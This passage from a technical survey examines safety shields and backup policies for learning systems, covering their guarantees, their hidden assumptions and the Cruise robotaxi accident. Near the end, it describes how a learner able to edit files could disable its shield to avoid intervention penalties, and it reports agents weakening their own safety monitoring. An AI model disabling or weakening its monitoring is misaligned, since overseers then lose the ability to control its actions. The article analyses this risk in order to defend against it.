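The theorem in the paper doesn't cover these runs, because it applies to filtered motion and assumes a simplified robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. It shows that a filter designed for continuous time also works in a simulator that advances in short steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The hardware tests show that a policy can keep behaving safely after its filter is removed, but they don't bound how often it will fail.

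### Avoiding interventions is not the same as doing the task

A policy trained only to avoid interventions may succeed without being useful. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander, where an expert presses an emergency stop if the lander descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid the stop by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. The policy trained with RLIF, an existing method that uses only the intervention signal, learned to stay in the air.

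Only the expert's policy minimizes interventions if the expert stops every action that differs from its own, but a wide range of policies do, many of them useless, if it stops just one dangerous action. SAILR uses the task reward to narrow the choice, but Pronovost and colleagues study the case where the learner doesn't know the reward.

Their method, RIFT, starts from a policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating recorded behaviour. It then maximises the discounted sum of

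−(probability of an intervention) − ω · KL(π, π₀),

where the last part measures how far the new policy π departs from the old one in the current state, and ω sets its weight. If some policy can avoid interventions completely, then as ω approaches zero, RIFT favours intervention-free behaviour that π₀ considers likely. RLIF, in the same limit, treats all allowed behaviour as equally good and favours randomness.

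RIFT did better than RLIF in simulated tests with experts of varying strictness, especially when interventions were rare and the starting policy was good. It also did better when the expert reacted late. Pronovost and colleagues then tested a case where they expected RIFT to fail, using a starting policy that had learned only from interventions. That policy succeeded in almost 50% of runs, and RIFT barely changed this rate because the starting policy contained no further information about the task.

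## The assumptions behind the guarantees and what happens when they fail

The guarantees in the earlier sections bound different quantities and require different things of the backup or expert policy. In the table, T is the number of steps in a run.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Horizon | What the designer must know | What the backup or expert must achieve, and from where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
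| Deterministic recoverability | failure probability, at zero | unlimited | the exact dynamics and an invariant terminal safe set | reach that set within N steps from the start; the shield checks later states |
| Fixed threshold θ at each step | failure probability, at 1 − (1 − θ)^T | T steps | the transition probabilities | offer an action with risk at most θ in every state the run reaches |
| Step budgets | failure probability, at the backup's own risk plus the budget | the whole run | the backup's risk after each action | a low failure probability from the start |
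| State augmentation | failure probability, at the budget | the whole run | the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety | some policy must meet the budget from the start |
| Policy ratio | failure probability, at α^T times the base policy's | T steps | both policies' action probabilities and the base policy's risk, but not the dynamics | a low failure probability from the usual starting states |
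| Expert takeover | discounted number of unsafe steps | unlimited, but discounted | the expert's action probabilities and error rate | err with probability at most ε in every state the learner can reach |
| Learned model | failure probability, at p + δ | a run of stated length | an error bound for the model that holds with confidence 1 − δ | reach safety with high probability from every state the shield approves |

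*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound for a fixed threshold θ. An approved action leads immediately to failure with probability at most θ, so the system survives each step with probability at least 1 − θ, provided that the shield always has an action to approve. For the looping rover with θ = 0.03, the bound on the probability of failure over 100 steps is 0.95, while the true probability is 0.64.

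Expert takeover makes the strongest assumption about the second policy, because the expert has to be reliable in every state where the learner might hand over control. With a risk budget, the backup policy only has to be reliable from the initial state, because the shield counts any action that leads to a more dangerous state against the budget.

The earlier discussion covered errors in learned models, biased tests and expert error rates. Most of these guarantees also depend on other conditions that the table leaves out.

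### Failures missing from the list

A shield protects only against the failures its model represents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system can enter a dangerous state if the shield's model wrongly treats that state as harmless, because the shield will allow it.

Omitting a type of failure can even make a dangerous action look safer. Suppose a trip from "near" has a 10% chance of ending in soft sand, where the rover stays forever, and the designer has listed only crashing as a failure. A rover in the sand can't crash, so the calculated failure probability there is 0, the same as at the dock. The added risk of a trip falls from 0.0198 to 0.0168, and with a total budget of 0.10 the shield allows five trips instead of four. The probability of a crash is 0.076, within the limit, but the rover gets stuck in 40% of runs.

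With a bound on the probability of reaching the dock, getting stuck in the sand would count as a failure even if nobody had listed it. That bound wouldn't help if the model left out the sand altogether. The policy ratio bound would still help, because it applies to every possible outcome. If the base policy rarely gets stuck in sand, a new policy can get stuck at most α^T times as often.

### When the sensors misreport the state

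If a camera mistakes "far" for "near", the shield checks the wrong state and approves exploring, which has a 10% chance of an immediate crash.

Suppose the rover is equally likely to be at "near" or "far", and its camera reports "near". The camera gives this report with probability 0.9 at "near" and 0.2 at "far". By Bayes' rule, the rover is at "near" with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) would block exploring here, because it considers every state the system might be in, however unlikely. A shield that relied on the single estimate of 0.82 would allow exploring if the required probability were 0.8. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also accounts for uncertainty about the camera. If the two reporting probabilities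 are known only to lie in the ranges 0.8–0.95 and 0.1–0.3, the rover's probability of being at "near" could be as low as 0.73. That is below 0.8, so this shield would block exploring.

The method requires known dynamics and labelled examples of what the sensors report in each state. It calculates an exact binomial interval for the probability of each report in each state, so that all the intervals are correct together with confidence 1 − δ. During a run, it tracks a set of beliefs, each a probability distribution over the states. It makes this set somewhat larger than necessary so that linear programming can handle the calculation. An action passes if, under every belief in the set, it is safe in the true state with probability at least β. If a safe action keeps the system inside the safe set with probability at least γ, then, with confidence 1 − δ, the system stays safe for H steps with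 probability at least (βγ)^H.

This bound weakens quickly as runs get longer. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the highest value in the experiments, it guarantees only a 0.36 probability that a 20-step run is safe. Raising that probability to 0.99 would require a β of 0.9995.

The experiments included a taxiing aircraft, with perception errors taken from real data, and a grid of obstacles in which 50 states produced only three different observations. There was no backup policy, so a run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures, over 200 runs.

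| What the shield considers | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Every possible state (Carr and colleagues) | not stated | almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| A single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| A set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Tracking a set of beliefs led to fewer failures than tracking a single belief, but on the grid it also finished fewer runs safely (14%, compared with 32%). On a cart-pole task, where the observations almost identified the state, every shield that could run completed 97% to 99% of runs. Getting stuck because the shield blocks every action isn't necessarily safe. An aircraft, for example, still needs someone to take over when this happens.

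Scarbro and colleagues handle perception errors with conformal prediction, which adjusts the perception system to output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. That probability holds only for data like those used for the adjustment, and a new policy may visit different states. In a separate taxiing comparison, the most cautious setting of this shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%.

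### When the dynamics change

Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system differs significantly from the model. Suppose worn wheels raise the rover's chance of crashing on the drive home from "far" from 0.02 to 0.10. A shield that still uses the old figure allows four trips, and the failure probability is 0.35 instead of 0.087.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, presents a way to detect when a system departs from its model. The method starts with a computer-checked proof that a controller is safe for a given model, and derives two run-time tests from it. One checks whether the proof covers a proposed action, and the other checks whether the last change in the system's state fits the model. While every change fits, the learner can choose only actions that the proof covers, and the safety theorem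 holds. After a mismatch, the learner may take any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. The second test detects a departure only after it has happened, and it assumes that the learner observes the full state.

They tried this on a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. With an accurate model, the monitored policy crashed from none of 12,848 starting states, while ordinary Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, crashed from more than 10,000. But the monitored car fell too far behind from at least 96% of the starting states. In a second test, the gap between the cars suddenly shrank with 5% probability, which the model didn't allow for. The monitored policy then crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on the length of training. Falling behind probably helped, since it left more room for such jumps.

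In a further test with the probability of a jump raised to 50%, the policy crashed from 41 starting states. Rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the model described reduced that number to 34.

A single transition that the model rules out shows that the real system differs from the model, but a change in probabilities is harder to detect. The rover's model already includes crashes on the drive home, so one crash doesn't contradict it. With worn wheels, the first crash would come on the tenth drive on average, which is too late to save that rover.

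### When the check or the switch is late

The proofs assume that the check finishes in time and that the backup policy takes over immediately. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a shield that ignores delays would allow a state 30 metres from an obstacle. If the brakes engage half a second late, the car travels 10 metres first and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. Including the delay in the model prevents this by raising the required distance to 35 metres.

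A slow safety check is less dangerous than a slow switch to the backup, because a shield like Bastani's can reject any action whose check hasn't finished. But if checks often run out of time, the backup will be in control for much of the run. Scarbro and Mangal's set-of-beliefs method was practical for tasks with 16 and 50 states but not for tasks with 82 and 344.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies an algorithm with real-time guarantees to one-tenth-scale racing cars. The algorithm computes a region containing every position the car could reach in the near future, allowing for bounded errors in the model and sensors. If this region overlaps an obstacle or the predicted region of another car, a safety controller takes over. The system ran in simulation and on embedded hardware.

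The calculation covers only a short time ahead and assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction, so a car that swerves can leave its predicted region. Musau and colleagues also report that Allen and colleagues had earlier made such checks about 10,000 times faster by approximating the reachable states with machine learning. The faster version gives only a statistical guarantee.

### A fault shared with the backup: the Cruise accident

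Suppose the learned policy and the backup policy each miss 1% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.01% of cases. If one faulty camera causes all the errors, both miss it in 1% of cases, and the backup adds no protection.

A shared fault contributed to an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 mph and braked to a stop with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise released the investigation it had commissioned, which includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

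The pull-over was a kind of backup policy. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was designed to minimise safety risks and disruption after a collision by either pulling over out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on factors such as which part of the car was hit.

Exponent found that the car responded incorrectly because its estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate nearby objects detected only her raised leg. The tracking system, which the car also used for ordinary driving, placed her at the car's side instead of in front. The collision detector relied on that position and classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

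A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car kept searching for a place to stop.

The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this gave the remote staff no time to assess the situation. They connected when the car was already pulling over. The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body had made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault detector that used wheel-speed sensors and didn't depend on the tracking system. Without this detector, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

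Braking sooner might also have prevented the impact. Koopman, citing Exponent's calculations, writes that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the collision. It sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. In its own summary, Exponent more cautiously says that the collision may not have been avoidable.

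### Whether the safe state is safe

Such a manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term refers to a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. A parked car's safety depends on where people are, including under the car, and Cruise's software had lost track of the pedestrian.

Moving to a safe state can also be more dangerous than staying put. A recoverability check covers the whole path, but only for failures in the model and only from the measured state.

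Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary in this accident. But stopping in traffic has its own risks, and Cruise's cars had already blocked streets and got in the way of emergency responders. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it holds up traffic.

Test mileage would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the accident, its cars had driven about five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the 3/N rule, this record shows only that pedestrian injuries happen less than once in about 1.7 million miles, with 95% confidence.

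### When the learner can alter the switch

The proofs hold whatever the learned policy proposes, but they assume that it can affect the system only through its proposals. It must not be able to change the shield's threshold, the sensor readings, the backup policy or the connection between them. The rover's steering commands can't change any of these, but a software agent that can edit files on the computer running its shield might. If the switch to the backup policy is disabled, the failure probability is that of the learned policy alone, which is 1 for a rover that explores forever.

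Penalising interventions, as SAILR does, makes this assumption more important, because the policy could also avoid the penalty by disabling the switch. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) covers two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring.

### The reply: test each assumption

Defenders of these methods reply that the assumptions are explicit, so engineers can test them one at a time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the assumptions into a contract for each component. A perception system's contract, for example, would list the sensor quality, delays and operating conditions it requires, and the requirements its output should meet under those conditions. If a condition no longer holds,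 the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded instead of passing on a doubtful result.

Such tests can contribute to the overall bound. By the union bound,

P(failure) ≤ (bound if every assumption holds) + Σ P(assumption i fails during the run).

Adding the probability that each assumption is violated to the bound on failure is valid even if one fault breaks several assumptions at once. If there are five assumptions and each is violated in at most 0.1% of runs, together they add at most 0.005 to the bound. Showing with 95% confidence that a single assumption meets the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 independent runs without a violation.

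The tests also have to include the situations that can make the system fail. In the Cruise accident, the car would have made an emergency stop if it had located the impact correctly, and a correct map would have shown that it was already in an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no contributing hardware or software faults in the car's maintenance records, so a routine check for broken parts would have missed the problem. A test with a person lying low in front of the bumper might have revealed it.
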